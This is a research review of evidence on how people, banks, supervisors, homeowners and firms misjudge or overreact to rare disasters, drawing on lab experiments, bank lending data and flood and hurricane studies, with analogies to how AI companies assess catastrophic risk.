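*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. On average, the choices of people who read the odds differed from those of people who sampled outcomes by 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. When one option was certain, the gap was about 20 points and grew as the event became rarer. When both options were risky, the gap was almost zero on one of the measures.

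Small samples were the largest cause. In 36 percent of the choices from experience, people never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) argue against the view that small samples fully explain how people reason about rare events, a view they attribute to the psychologists Fox and Hadar.

Several teams tested the idea by making the samples more accurate, for example by requiring 100 draws. The gap in these studies still averaged 14.8 points, but it ranged from 3.5 to 26.1. In two of them, experimenters gave one person a written description of the exact frequencies another person had drawn. The gap shrank to 4.8 points in one and 10 in the other. However, this method can hide a real difference. If the first person to draw never saw the win of 32, the second reads a choice between nothing for certain and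 3 for certain, and everyone picks the 3.

These results vary too much to give a reliable estimate of how much of the gap small samples cause. Wulff and colleagues also looked at choices in which the frequencies people saw fell within a tenth of the true odds. A gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data. People therefore seem to discount rare events somewhat even when their experience is accurate, and the remaining gap is better evidence of bias than the full gap.

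The availability heuristic suggests that people underweight rare events because those events have seldom happened recently. Hertwig and colleagues found some support for this: the second half of a student's draws predicted 75 percent of final choices, while the first half predicted 59 percent. But of 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues counted, 10 found that later draws mattered more, 9 found no difference and 2 found that earlier draws mattered more. The effect depended on letting people decide when to stop drawing, so some may have stopped because the latest draws had convinced them. These results weakly support the idea that people forget old disasters, though such short sessions hardly test it.

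### When people have both the odds and the experience

People who assess AI risk usually have some written estimate as well as their own experience, as do people deciding whether to insure against a known hazard. *Dynamics in Risk Taking with a Low-Probability Hazard* (Royal, 2016) reports an experiment with financial stakes in which people took more risk when they faced the same unlikely disaster repeatedly than when they faced it once.

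The psychologist Ben Newell and his colleagues studied such decisions in a simulated world. Players, mostly students, chose a house in one of three villages in each of 400 rounds. A house in the safe village earned about 10 points a round and was never hit by a disaster. A house in either of the other two earned about 15 but had a 0.9 percent chance each round of being hit by a disaster, which took away several hundred points. In one risky village, disasters were fairly common and hit few houses, while in the other they were rare and hit nearly all of them. Players knew these odds from the start.

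Participants received different amounts of news. One group learned only whether their own house had been hit, a second heard about their whole village, and a third heard about both risky villages. Newell, writing for UNSW (2015), reported that the group with the most information took the most risk. He suggested that regular news from everywhere had reinforced the impression that "most of the time nothing bad happens in the risky areas".

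A later experiment with 242 people did not reproduce that result. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022), which Newell co-wrote, describes this registered replication, a type of study in which researchers commit to their method in advance. Players who heard about every village took no more risk than those who heard only about their own, so there is little basis for expecting published reports of rare AI failures to make developers less careful.

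Liang and colleagues then pooled seven experiments with 841 students to see what players did immediately after a disaster. The odds were on the screen throughout, so players learned nothing new about them from being hit, and they lost points if they moved. Yet 70 percent of the 681 students who were hit at least once moved house in the round after their first disaster. Of those who moved, 185 chose another house in the same village, where the risk was identical.

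This is close to a pure case of overcorrection, because the players paid for a precaution that no new evidence supported. The share of players moving then fell quickly, to 25 percent in the next round and 20 percent in the one after. The 261 students who suffered at least three disasters reacted in much the same way each time, and those who moved to the safe village must later have gone back to a risky one. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that some players may have suspected a hidden pattern in the disasters, in which case moving would have made sense to them.

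Players also responded more strongly to larger disasters. After a disaster that hit nearly every house, 52 percent of the affected players left the village, compared with 28 percent after a small one, although the chance of losing one's own house was the same in both places. If people respond similarly to AI incidents, a spectacular failure would change behavior more than a series of minor ones that add up to the same risk.

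### Near misses can reassure or alarm

Players in the simulated world sometimes saw neighboring houses destroyed while their own survived. Such a near miss raised the share who moved by 14 percentage points in the village with rare, widespread disasters and by 8 points in the other village. A direct hit raised the share by 53 and 45 points, respectively. Disasters in a different village had no measurable effect on moving.

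Other research suggests that near misses can make people less careful. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers judge a near miss as a success and so feel safer afterward. They distinguish the risk people feel from the statistical risk they could calculate, so in their account someone can report the same probability as before but be more comfortable with it. To isolate the effect in one experiment, they gave all participants the same data on failures and added a paragraph about a near miss for only one group.

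A later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin is about how people interpret near misses. People who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate later danger and make riskier decisions, according to the paper's abstract, which Schneier (2015) quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. Someone who sees the same event as a disaster that almost occurred has a reason to become more careful.

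This may explain why Liang and colleagues found some extra caution. Their players saw burned houses next door, so it was hard to think of the round as a success. A near miss that leaves no damage is easier to dismiss. The disabling of Anthropic's biological filters was a near miss of this kind, since a review found no evidence of misuse.

We can calculate how much reassurance is reasonable by applying the same starting belief as before, Gamma(1, 10 years), to the rate of dangerous events and assuming that half of them end in disaster. After ten years with no dangerous event, the estimate is 0.05 dangerous events and 0.025 disasters a year. If one dangerous event occurred in those ten years but ended harmlessly, the estimate is 0.10 dangerous events and 0.05 disasters a year. Someone who treats that near miss as a quiet period would estimate 0.025 disasters a year, which is half the correct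 figure.

A harmless ending is some evidence that the safeguards work. Suppose people don't know what share of dangerous events end in disaster and treat every share from zero to one as equally likely. One harmless ending lowers their expected share from a half to a third, which gives 0.033 disasters a year. That is lower than 0.05 but a third higher than if nothing had happened. Some relief is justified, but in this example a near miss should leave people more worried than an uneventful decade would.

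### Fear after a bust

People can also become more cautious without changing their estimate of the odds. Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion*, recruited 162 financial professionals at a trade fair. Each watched an animated chart of an invented stock market that was either booming or crashing, and answered questions about how to invest in such conditions. This was a form of priming, which means bringing an idea to mind before an unrelated task.

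The professionals then chose how much of 200 Swiss francs to bet on a draw from a box with one red and one yellow ball. Yellow paid two and a half times the stake, and red lost it. One in five participants, picked at random, received real money. Those who had seen the boom bet 57.7 percent of their money on average, and those who had seen the crash bet 45.2 percent. In another version, the professionals did not know the mix of balls, and the average bets were 50.3 and 41.9 percent.

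The odds in the first version were plainly 50–50, so the charts could not have changed anyone's estimate. In the version with an unknown mix, the two groups made similar guesses about the share of winning balls, but the crash group reported more fear, and more fearful people bet less. In a follow-up, Cohn and colleagues threatened volunteers with electric shocks during an investment task. They took less risk when they expected painful shocks than mild ones, and this effect came from the expectation rather than the shock itself.

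Fear of this kind would change how heavily an organization weighs a risk without changing its estimate of that risk. A delayed release after a frightening failure would therefore not show that the company's experts had changed their minds.

The boom-and-bust result is uncertain. Koenig-Kersting and Trautmann, in *Countercyclical risk aversion*, repeated the experiment with students and found no effect on investment, no consistent emotional reaction and no link between fear and the amount invested. They attribute this to a difference between professionals and other people. The original finding may also have been partly luck, since psychologists have failed to reproduce many other priming results and Cohn and colleagues had only about 80 people per group. We cannot distinguish these explanations from this repeat because it tested students rather than professionals.

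There is separate evidence that fear makes people avoid risk. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, in *Time Varying Risk Aversion*, surveyed clients of an Italian bank and found them much more averse to risk after the 2008 crisis. The crisis could have frightened the clients, but it could also have changed their finances and expectations, so Guiso and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment. The guaranteed sum that people would accept in place of a gamble was 27 percent smaller among those who had watched a horror film than among those who had not. Watching a film gives people no information about the odds of a gamble, so the difference is hard to explain as learning.

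Fear can also lead people to gather more information. In two studies of sampling listed by Wulff and colleagues, fearful participants typically drew 45 outcomes before choosing, while happy participants drew 28 in one study and 6 in the other. After an AI incident, fear might cause both unnecessary delay and useful extra testing.

### From individuals to organizations

Experimenters assign people to groups at random and change one thing at a time, so they can show that a burned house or an expected shock caused a change in behavior. However, their participants decide alone and for small sums. Higher stakes may not be enough to remove the errors. In one study included by Wulff and colleagues, paying ten times as much raised the number of draws from 11 to 33, but a gap of 13 percentage points remained. Expertise did not protect the professionals at the trade fair either, since those who traded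 often or knew more about finance reacted to the charts at least as strongly as the rest. But the largest prize there was 500 francs, and nobody's job or company depended on the result.

The events in these experiments are also much more frequent than an AI catastrophe. Hertwig and colleagues counted anything with a probability of 20 percent or less as rare. The gap widened as the tested events became rarer, but none were nearly as rare as a disaster that nobody has yet seen.

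Records might help an organization in ways these experiments barely explore. A company can combine the experience of thousands of staff and keep accounts of failures that happened before most of them joined. But the players in the simulated world saw the odds in every round, and many still moved after a disaster and soon went back. Staff can ignore a written risk estimate just as easily if nobody has to act on it.

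Committees could make judgments of rare risks better or worse. A member who remembers an old failure can remind the others, but if they have all worked through the same quiet years, their agreement adds little evidence. Players in the simulated world also had no manager asking why a release was late and no colleague whose bonus depended on their decisions.

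## What banks and their supervisors did in good times and after crises

Bank records show what banks lent, charged and lost, but only occasionally what anyone believed, so researchers have mostly had to infer beliefs from behavior.

### Lending to developing countries before 1982

In August 1982 a debt crisis broke out among developing countries that had borrowed heavily from foreign banks. Guttentag and Herring report that four months later, nine major US banks had an average exposure of 48.8 percent of their capital to borrowers in Brazil and 45.2 percent to borrowers in Mexico. Together, these exposures came to about $27 billion, against total capital of $29 billion.

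US law at the time usually limited lending to any one borrower to 10 percent of the bank's capital, but the limit did not apply to countries. Regulators treated each Brazilian company or agency as a separate borrower if it had its own income. Yet all of them relied on Brazil's supply of foreign currency to repay dollar loans, so they could all stop paying at once.

The interest the banks charged is better evidence of a mistake than the size of their exposure, since the same banks had lent even more to borrowers in Japan (73.3 percent of capital) and Britain (55.2 percent). Guttentag and Herring cite work by the economist Sebastian Edwards, who used the interest rates on loans to five Latin American countries to estimate how likely lenders thought a default was. Between 1976 and 1980, the implied probability fell for Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay, rose slightly for Brazil and rose significantly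 only for Venezuela. The debts of all five countries grew throughout that period, and all five later had trouble paying.

Recent experience with foreign lending had been reassuring. From 1971 to 1980, Citibank lost an average of 0.29 percent of its foreign loans a year, compared with 0.70 percent of its domestic ones. But foreign lending tends to go well for long periods and then very badly. Of some 800 foreign bond issues sold in the United States in the 1920s, only two had any interruption in payments during the decade, but by 1937, 84 percent of the bonds were at least partly in default. Suppose such a collapse happens once every 50 years and costs lenders 30 percent of their foreign loans. Averaged over time, it would add 0.6 percentage points a year to losses, raising Citibank's foreign loss rate to 0.89 percent, above its domestic rate.

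By the 1970s, most of the bankers who remembered the defaults of the 1930s had left. Those who knew of the defaults could argue that the world had changed, since the International Monetary Fund now existed to help countries in difficulty. This was a reasonable argument for giving the old record less weight, but banks did little to replace that record with better information, and they routinely made loans without adequate figures on how much a country already owed.

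Guttentag and Herring warned in May 1980 that the danger was rising, and they debated the question with a Citibank economist in 1981, but banks still increased their short-term lending just before the crisis. Some of the money paid for capital flight, in which residents who had lost confidence in their own governments moved their savings abroad. The banks could have noticed this, because some of those savings were deposited with them.

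Mistaken beliefs seem to have been only part of the problem. In early 1982 a large Japanese bank gave Guttentag and Herring lists of the five countries with its highest lending quotas and the five to which it had lent most. The quotas were highest for the United States, West Germany, Canada, Australia and Switzerland, but the bank had lent most to Mexico, Brazil, Italy, England and Canada. The bank seems to have known where it would prefer to lend, but it lent where there were borrowers. In the fifteenth century, the Medici bank similarly wrote a strict ban on lending to rulers into its branches' founding agreements but then made exceptions, and royal defaults contributed to its decline.

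The 1982 case is therefore consistent with disaster myopia but does not prove it. Banks could also have charged low interest rates because they expected governments to rescue them, or because loan officers cared mainly about the current year's revenue.

### Lending as the last bad spell recedes

Berger and Udell (2002), in *The Institutional Memory Hypothesis and the Procyclicality of Bank Lending Behavior*, tested whether a bank's lending grew faster as more time passed since its last "bust". They defined the bust as the year in the past ten when the bank had set aside the most money to cover losses, relative to its total loans. They compared thousands of US banks between 1980 and 2000, each with its own history of trouble, because too much else changes around a single crisis to tell whether caution fades with time.

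Berger and Udell found that each additional year since the bust raised the annual growth of business loans by about 0.53 percentage points. After five years, growth was 2.65 points higher, a large difference when average growth was 6.52 percent. The result held in both decades and for banks of every size. They controlled for each bank's capital, profits and existing loan problems, and for local economic growth. In some tests they also removed anything that affected all banks in the same year, so a national boom could not have produced the result.

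Their explanation differs somewhat from Guttentag and Herring's. They argue that loan officers lose skill. New officers have never dealt with a wave of bad loans, and experienced ones get out of practice. Managers also have few recent failures to help them tell good officers from bad ones. On this account, officers could correctly estimate how often borrowers default overall and still fail to spot which ones will.

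The evidence from loan prices is less consistent. Banks with less than $1 billion in assets cut the extra interest they charged for risk, and the smallest cut it by about a quarter of a percentage point over five years. Larger banks hardly changed it. In a Federal Reserve survey covering 1990 to 2000, senior managers of large banks did not report easing their standards as time passed since a bust. They may not have known what their loan officers were doing, may have been trying to offset it, or may have been reluctant to admit easing to the Federal Reserve, which supervises banks. Standards also may not have slipped, since faster lending does not prove that the additional loans were bad.

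The study is strong evidence that lending speeds up as trouble recedes, but weaker evidence about why. Lending could speed up without anyone misjudging a risk, because a bank that has recovered from a bust may have a backlog of good customers, or its managers may face less pressure from shareholders.

Cornand and Gimet (2011), in *The 2007-2008 financial crisis*, set out to test disaster myopia directly, using data on 7,360 banks in 151 countries from 2002 to 2009. They measured risk-taking by dividing each bank's liquid assets (cash and assets it can sell quickly) by its liabilities other than short-term funding. This ratio rose from the mid-2000s until 2007, then fell. It tended to be higher when the economy was growing and markets were calm. They concluded that banks had been myopic about disaster.

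Their evidence does not support so firm a conclusion. The measure rises when a bank relies more on short-term funding, which is risky, but also when it holds more liquid assets, which makes it safer. It does not capture how likely bankers thought a crisis was. The data cover only one boom and one crisis, and lenders withdrew much of the banks' short-term funding during the crisis, so some of the later fall may not have been the banks' choice.

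### Shareholders who were not paid for the risk

Share prices can help show what investors believe about the risk of a crash. Investors who expect a greater chance of a crash will pay less for a share, and the lower price gives them a higher average return to compensate for the risk. If they do not see the danger, they pay too much and earn less on average.

In *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, Baron and Xiong (2017) applied this reasoning to bank shares in 20 developed economies between 1920 and 2012. They measured credit booms by how much bank lending had grown relative to the economy over three years, and counted a crash whenever a country's bank shares fell by more than 30 percent in a quarter. The table shows what followed when credit growth was one standard deviation higher.

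| Period after the credit growth | Usual chance of a crash | Increase in that chance | Change in average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8.0% | 2.7 points | −3.2 points |
| Two years | 13.9% | 3.3 points | −6.0 points |
| Three years | 19.3% | 5.4 points | −11.4 points |

Shareholders took on more risk and earned less for it. In the three years after the largest 5 percent of booms, bank shares fell about 31 percent behind a safe investment (37.3 percent in the logarithmic returns that Baron and Xiong use). Investors who are comfortable with risk might accept a small reward for bearing it, but they have no reason to hold shares that they expect to do worse than a safe investment. The figures on bank lending were public at the time. Baron and Xiong conclude that shareholders were too optimistic.

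This is the best evidence in the banking literature that people held mistaken beliefs, and incentives do not easily explain it. Managers may gain from risks that hurt their shareholders, but the shareholders could have sold their shares. Rescues also tend to protect depositors and other creditors more than shareholders. Baron and Xiong infer that giving shareholders more control over managers would not be enough to prevent crises, because the shareholders do not see the risk either.

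It is less certain that the mistake was unreasonable, because an investor in 1925 could look up how fast credit was growing but did not have 90 years of data showing what usually followed. The estimate for the largest booms also rests on only 19 three-year periods. Baron and Xiong measured the growth of credit, not the time since the last crisis, so their findings show that investors neglect danger during booms but not that they had gradually forgotten it.

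There is less evidence about the bankers themselves. Baron and Xiong cite a study of employees who worked in securitization, the business of packaging mortgages into securities, before the 2008 crisis. These employees bought second homes more aggressively than comparison groups and lost more as a result. That they exposed their own savings is consistent with misjudging the risk. Baron and Xiong also cite research arguing that leading investment banks had considered a housing crash before the crisis but gave it too low a probability.

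### Banks that lived through trouble

In *Does a Bank's History Affect Its Risk-Taking?*, Bouwman and Malmendier (2015) used US data from 1984 to 2010 to show that banks that had survived a period with too little capital later held more of it. These banks also had fewer bad loans and steadier earnings 10 to 25 years afterward. If people simply forgot disasters, the effects of a bad experience would disappear within a few years. Effects this lasting are closer to the Bayesian benchmark than to the availability heuristic.

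However, this result may overstate how much the surviving banks learned, because some banks that ran short of capital and did not change probably failed and dropped out of the data.

By contrast, Bouwman and Malmendier found that banks that had watched many others fail took more risk. This resembles the reassuring effect of a near miss, since a bank that survives while others collapse may conclude that it was better run. But Yi Liu, Khalid Nainar and a co-author found in *Organizational Memory and Bank Accounting Conservatism* (2021) that US banks became more cautious in their accounts after other banks' failures as well as after their own trouble, recognizing bad news sooner and setting aside more for loan losses. Both findings could be right, because auditors and supervisors may insist on cautious accounts after a crisis even if a bank's managers have not become more cautious about lending.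 So it is unclear whether an accident at one AI company would make its competitors more careful.

Executives also carry experience from one bank to another. Yu, in *Do bank CEOs learn from banking crises?*, studies chief executives who had worked in states where many banks failed during the savings and loan crisis, a wave of failures among US mortgage lenders in the 1980s. The banks they later ran took less risk and came through 2008 better. These executives were most cautious about the kinds of risk that had caused the earlier crisis. *CEOs' Prior Professional Experiences and Bank Risk*, which covers 658 US bank chief executives from 1992 to 2022, also links earlier work at a distressed bank with holding more capital and more liquid assets. Recent bad experiences had more influence than old ones, and good experiences had none. Experience may not have caused all of the difference, because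 cautious boards may prefer cautious executives.

Experience of other dangers may matter too. Bos and Li found that Californian banks with greater experience of earthquakes held more capital and less real estate. They attribute part of this to changed perceptions of risk and part to earthquakes' effect on local deposits.

There is also strong evidence that banks did not learn from crises. In 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, a large hedge fund nearly collapsed, and the shares of several big US banks fell by about half. *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011) found that the banks that suffered most then also did worse in the next crisis. Each percentage point that a bank's shares lost in 1998 was associated with an additional loss of 0.66 points a year between July 2007 and December 2008. The average chance of failure was 7.5 percent, and it was 5 percentage points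 higher for banks whose 1998 returns were one standard deviation lower.

In 2008 the chief executive of Lehman Brothers, who had also run the firm during the 1998 crisis, said of that crisis, "We learned a ton." Lehman went bankrupt a few months later. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that keeping the same chief executive did not explain why the same banks did badly in both crises. Those banks had borrowed more, relied more on short-term funding and grown faster beforehand. They may have kept this business model because it was profitable between crises, in which case their managers could have understood the risk. Either way, an organization's claim to have learned from a failure is poor evidence of how it will behave.

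### Whether lenders tighten too far

From 1989 to 1992, US bank lending to businesses fell by about 23 percent after inflation, and loans to small borrowers fell by roughly 38 percent. This period is often called a "credit crunch", in which banks refuse loans even to customers who could repay them. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, later said the problem at the bottom of a cycle is that banks make no loans at all, good or bad.

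Lending can fall this far without excessive fear. In a recession, fewer businesses want to borrow, and more of those that do are likely to default. Banks that have lost capital have to rebuild it, and supervisors may press them to do so. Berger and Udell add that loan officers spend more of their time on existing bad loans, which leaves less time for new loans.

Researchers try to isolate the effect of fear by comparing banks that are alike in these other respects. Berger and Udell's results imply that lending grows most slowly right after a bust, even among banks with similar capital, profits and local conditions. But this shows only that recently troubled banks are more cautious than others. To show that they are too cautious, a researcher would need to know whether the customers they turned away would have repaid, and nobody keeps records of loans that banks did not make.

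Share prices again provide indirect evidence. Baron and Xiong found that after the sharpest 5 percent of credit contractions, bank shares returned 28.3 percent more than a safe investment over three years. The figure was 17.9 percent after all periods of below-median credit growth. The difference of ten points or so could mean that investors had exaggerated the danger and priced the shares too low, or that they judged the danger correctly but demanded a larger reward for bearing it because they were poorer or more frightened. Guiso and colleagues' survey of Italian bank clients after 2008 is consistent with the second explanation. Excessive fear is therefore harder to identify than excessive optimism, because compensation for risk can explain a high return but not a negative expected one.

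Some reactions to a crisis are also slower than Herring's chart suggests. US banks waited until 1987 and 1988 to set aside billions of dollars against their loans to developing countries, which Herring describes as a belated acknowledgment of losses. Guttentag and Herring explain that a bank may even lend more to a country in trouble, because it would lose its earlier loans if the country defaulted, and it hopes new loans will keep payments going until the country recovers. An organization that has already committed to something risky may have similar reasons to play down a failure.

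According to Herring, a new management team may set aside far more for losses than it needs, because it can blame the losses on its predecessors and report better results later. This would look exactly like overcorrection even if the team estimated the risk accurately.

### Supervisors over the same cycle

Supervisors do not earn bonuses for lending, so a cycle in their judgments would be harder to explain by pay. Berger, Kyle and Scalise (2001), in *Did U.S. Bank Supervisors Get Tougher during the Credit Crunch?*, looked for such a cycle in confidential examination records from 1986 to 1998. US examiners gave each bank a score from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest), based on its capital, loan quality, management, earnings and access to cash. They also marked individual loans as substandard, doubtful or lost.

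Banks are in worse shape during a recession, so worse scores then are not evidence that examiners have become harsher. Berger and colleagues therefore estimated the score each bank would normally receive, using the same financial information that examiners had, including how the bank compared with similar ones. They then tested whether banks in the same condition received worse scores during the credit crunch and better ones during the boom of 1993 to 1998.

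Examiners did become slightly tougher and then slightly softer. Berger and colleagues estimate that the changes affected the classification of at most 1 percent of loans and the scores of about 3 percent of banks. The effect on lending was at most 1 percent of banks' assets. Changes in examiners' standards thus explain little of the 23 percent fall in business lending or its 50 percent rise in the boom. Even these small estimates may be too high, since a bank's condition could have worsened in ways that examiners noticed but the data did not capture.

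The softening was also partly deliberate. In 1993 the federal agencies announced a joint program to encourage lending, because they thought credit had become too hard to get. One measure let sound banks make some small business loans with minimal paperwork, without criticism from examiners. The agencies were openly changing policy in response to a suspected overcorrection, which does not suggest that examiners had forgotten the risks. After the 2008 crisis, economists at the Federal Reserve also asked whether unduly strict ratings might be holding back the economy.

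Herring points to a different weakness, which is that supervisors lose influence during a boom. They have great difficulty restraining a bank that is highly profitable and has few losses, even if they believe it is becoming more vulnerable. After a crisis, their influence soars. A supervisor's risk estimate could therefore stay constant through the cycle while its influence on banks' decisions falls and then rises. Examination scores would not reveal this, because they record supervisors' conclusions, not whether banks heeded them. Outside evaluators of AI companies are in a weaker position than bank supervisors, because most cannot order a company to do anything.

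### Which bank measures could work for AI

Several of these methods could be adapted to AI companies, though most would need information that companies do not yet publish in a comparable form.

| Bank measure | Nearest AI counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to one country as a share of capital | Number of customers relying on one model or safeguard | An estimate of the damage if it fails |
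| Loan losses | Reports of incidents and near misses | Enough events and a common scale of severity |
| Growth in lending | Growth in hours of agent operation | Consistent public figures |
| Interest charged for risk | Share of computing power spent on monitoring | A market price for catastrophic risk |
| Bank share prices | Share prices of listed AI companies | Losses that fall mainly on shareholders |
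| Examiners' scores | Outside evaluators' reviews | A fixed scale and regular examinations |
| Executives' past experience of crises | Managers' past experience of AI failures | A long enough history of serious failures |

The lack of loss data is the most serious gap. A bank finds out within a few years which of its loans have failed and how much it has lost, and Berger and Udell had more than 200,000 yearly observations of individual banks. If all twelve AI companies with safety frameworks had published comparable figures since late 2023, researchers would have fewer than 40 yearly observations. Ordinary AI failures are more common, but researchers may learn as little from them about a catastrophe as Citibank learned about the 1982 debt crisis from its small foreign losses in the 1970s.

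Share prices are also less informative about the risk of an AI catastrophe than about the risk of a banking crisis. A banking crisis hurts bank shareholders directly, so they have good reason to think about that risk. If most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on the public, investors could judge its probability correctly and still pay a high price for the shares.

Berger and colleagues' approach to studying supervisors is more promising because it does not require disasters. A researcher could collect evaluators' ratings from before and after a salient incident and compare models with similar abilities, test results and safeguards. Harsher ratings afterward for models on which the incident had no bearing would be evidence of overcorrection, and an unexplained return to milder ratings during a quiet period would suggest disaster myopia. For this to work, evaluators would have to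 use the same rating scale in every review.

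## What floods, hurricanes and industrial accidents show

With floods and hurricanes, researchers can usually rule out a change in the danger itself, which they can rarely do with bank records. They can also measure how many years people's caution lasts.

### How fast concern fades after a flood

Ordinary home insurance in the United States does not cover floods, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. A federal program sets the prices nationally and does not raise them for places that have just had a flood. If the number of policies changes after a flood, the cause is therefore probably a change in homeowners' thinking rather than in the price.

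Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance policies in communities across most of the country from 1990 to 2007. In the year of a major flood, the number of policies per person was 8 percent higher than the year before. The increase peaked at 9 percent a year later, then shrank steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect it. Communities that flooded again showed the same rise and fall. Homeowners reacted about as strongly to floods that caused less costly damage as to those that caused more.

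They also reacted to floods they had only seen on television. American local stations broadcast to fixed areas, which can be very large (the Minneapolis area stretches more than 400 miles). In years with a major flood in their area, stations ran over three times as many stories about large floods. Flood insurance purchases rose by about 3 percent in communities that stayed dry but shared a television area with a flooded one. This was a third of the rise in flooded communities, and it lasted six years. The size of the rise did not depend on how far a community was from the flood. People also did not react more when the flooded county had a flood history like their own, although such a flood should be better evidence of their own risk. Social media may matter less. *Temporal Dynamics of Social Media Impact on Flood Insurance Take-Up* (Veigel, Kreibich and colleagues, 2026) found only a modest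 link between flood-related posts and insurance, and its direction depended on whether people posted during the flood or after it.

Sound learning could explain some of the rise and fall, but probably not all of it. Gallagher compared flooded communities with others in the same state and year, which should largely cancel out the gradual decline that quiet years justify and isolate the weight people give to one additional flood. If a community has 50 years of records, one more flood adds about 1/51, or 2.0 percentage points, to a Bayesian's estimate of the yearly chance of a flood (leaving aside the starting belief). Nine years later it still adds 1/60, or 1.7 points, but the homeowners' extra caution had disappeared by then. Gallagher simulated a fuller version of this benchmark, which generally predicted a smaller jump and a slower decline than the insurance records show.

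A model in which old floods count for less fits better. Suppose each year's experience counts for only 80 percent as much a year later. All of the past then carries the weight of about five years, so a new flood adds 20 percentage points to the estimate, but after nine years it adds less than 3. (The 80 percent is only an illustration.)

Gallagher could not tell whether homeowners forgot or moved away. About 5.5 percent of a typical county's residents were newcomers each year. If newcomers consider only the floods they have lived through, a community can forget a flood even though no individual does. A model built on this assumption also matched the data, and policies did fall faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones. However, the explanation also implies that counties with more newcomers should react more strongly to a flood, and they did not. An AI company with high staff turnover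 could forget an incident in the same way, unless new staff learn about incidents from before they joined.

Part of the pattern may come from the rules for disaster aid rather than from memory. Kousky (2017), in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?*, pointed out that people who accept federal disaster aid have to keep flood insurance for three years. Petkov and Ortega (2024), in *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery*, used this requirement to study New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Insurance take-up inside the official flood zone rose sharply, but the increase vanished after three years. The types of policy people bought there suggest they were meeting the aid requirement.

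Just outside the zone, the increase was still there about a decade later. Before Sandy, homeowners within 250 meters of the zone held about 26 policies for every 100 houses, compared with 78 inside it. Many had probably assumed they were safe. Sandy then flooded about 30 percent of the buildings in that strip. Petkov and Ortega conclude that these homeowners learned something new and acted on it permanently, while those inside the zone either already knew the risk or could not afford to keep paying.

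The aid requirement may therefore explain some of the fading that Gallagher measured, but it cannot easily explain why people bought insurance after watching a flood on television, since they would not have received aid for that flood.

### Managers who hoarded cash after a hurricane

Company managers have more help with decisions about risk than homeowners do. In *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, Dessaint and Matray (2017) tested whether managers also judge risk better, using the cash that companies hold in case a disaster interrupts their income. They studied 15 US hurricanes between 1989 and 2008, each of which did more than $5 billion of damage, and compared companies headquartered just outside the disaster area with companies farther away.

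The nearby companies built up extra cash, which peaked at about $15 million per company six to nine months after the storm. Their managers also became more likely to mention hurricanes as a risk in official filings, by 62 percent at the peak. Both effects disappeared within two years.

To test for overreaction, Dessaint and Matray first checked whether a hurricane strike gave managers reason to expect more of them. The frequency of hurricanes reaching the US mainland has shown no trend since 1850, and a strike in one year does not make another more likely. They then estimated that a direct hit reduced a company's market value by $14 million on average, and put a nearby company's chance of being hit at 6 to 9 percent, depending on which storms they counted. The expected loss was therefore only $0.8 to $1.3 million, but managers had set aside roughly what they would have needed if a hit were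 certain.

This comparison probably exaggerates the mistake, because a company still owns its cash reserve, whereas an insurance premium is spent. A reserve of $1 million would also cover little of a $14 million loss. If holding cash costs a company 3 percent a year in lost returns, holding $15 million costs $450,000 a year, which is less than the expected loss. However, Dessaint and Matray found that investors valued these companies' cash less after the storm, which suggests that shareholders thought the extra cash was wasteful.

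The timing is better evidence of bias, because the extra cash was gone two years later. Managers who had just discovered a risk they had been neglecting would have kept the cash, since the risk was still there, and Bayesian managers would have needed many quiet years to return to their old estimate. So the companies held either too much cash during those two years or too little before and after them. Dessaint and Matray favor the explanation that they held too much, because companies that a hurricane hit lost cash worth only about 0.6 percent of their assets, half of what their neighbors had added.

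Companies in other hurricane-prone parts of the country raised their cash holdings after a distant storm, and American companies in earthquake zones did so after violent earthquakes abroad. Disruption to the regional economy could also lead companies to save, but it would not explain these increases.

Companies reacted strongly to their first nearby hurricane and almost as strongly to their second, but hardly at all to later ones. They may have learned to judge the risk calmly or may have stopped paying attention to it. Large companies also reacted less than small ones. Dessaint and Matray attribute this partly to collective decision-making, which they measured by counting the word "committee" in company filings. But large companies could also borrow more easily and depended less on local business.

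Professional investors behave similarly. Alok, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk*, found that fund managers based in a disaster region avoided shares of local companies much more than distant managers did, and that the gap shrank over time. The nearby managers were not acting on better information, and after some disasters their caution cost their clients money. Fich and Xu (2025), in *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting?*, examined more than 350,000 fund votes on environmental proposals. Funds in areas just struck by a hurricane were more likely to support such proposals, even at companies the storm had not affected.

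### Why New Yorkers overestimated their flood risk

A survey in New York seems at first to contradict disaster myopia. In *Divergence between individual perceptions and objective indicators of tail risks*, Botzen, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2015) asked roughly 1,000 homeowners in the city's floodplains how often they expected a flood at their home and what it would cost. They compared the answers with a model based on 549 simulated storms, and counted any answer within 50 percent of the model's figure as correct. By that measure, 51 percent of homeowners overestimated the probability of a flood, 25 percent underestimated it and 24 percent got it right.

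The survey's timing probably explains this. Botzen and his co-authors had planned it for late 2012, but Sandy struck first, so they waited six months. By then two hurricanes had hit the city in two years, and about 70 percent of the respondents had suffered damage in Sandy. Herring's chart puts believed probability above true probability at this point. Botzen and his colleagues expect the estimates to fall if the city goes a long time without a flood. But they know of no similar survey from before 2011, so their results cannot show that the same people had underestimated the risk earlier.

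Even after Sandy, 28 percent said the probability of a flood was too low to worry about. These people were no more likely than others to live where the modeled risk was low, which is what one would expect if they were using the threshold heuristic.

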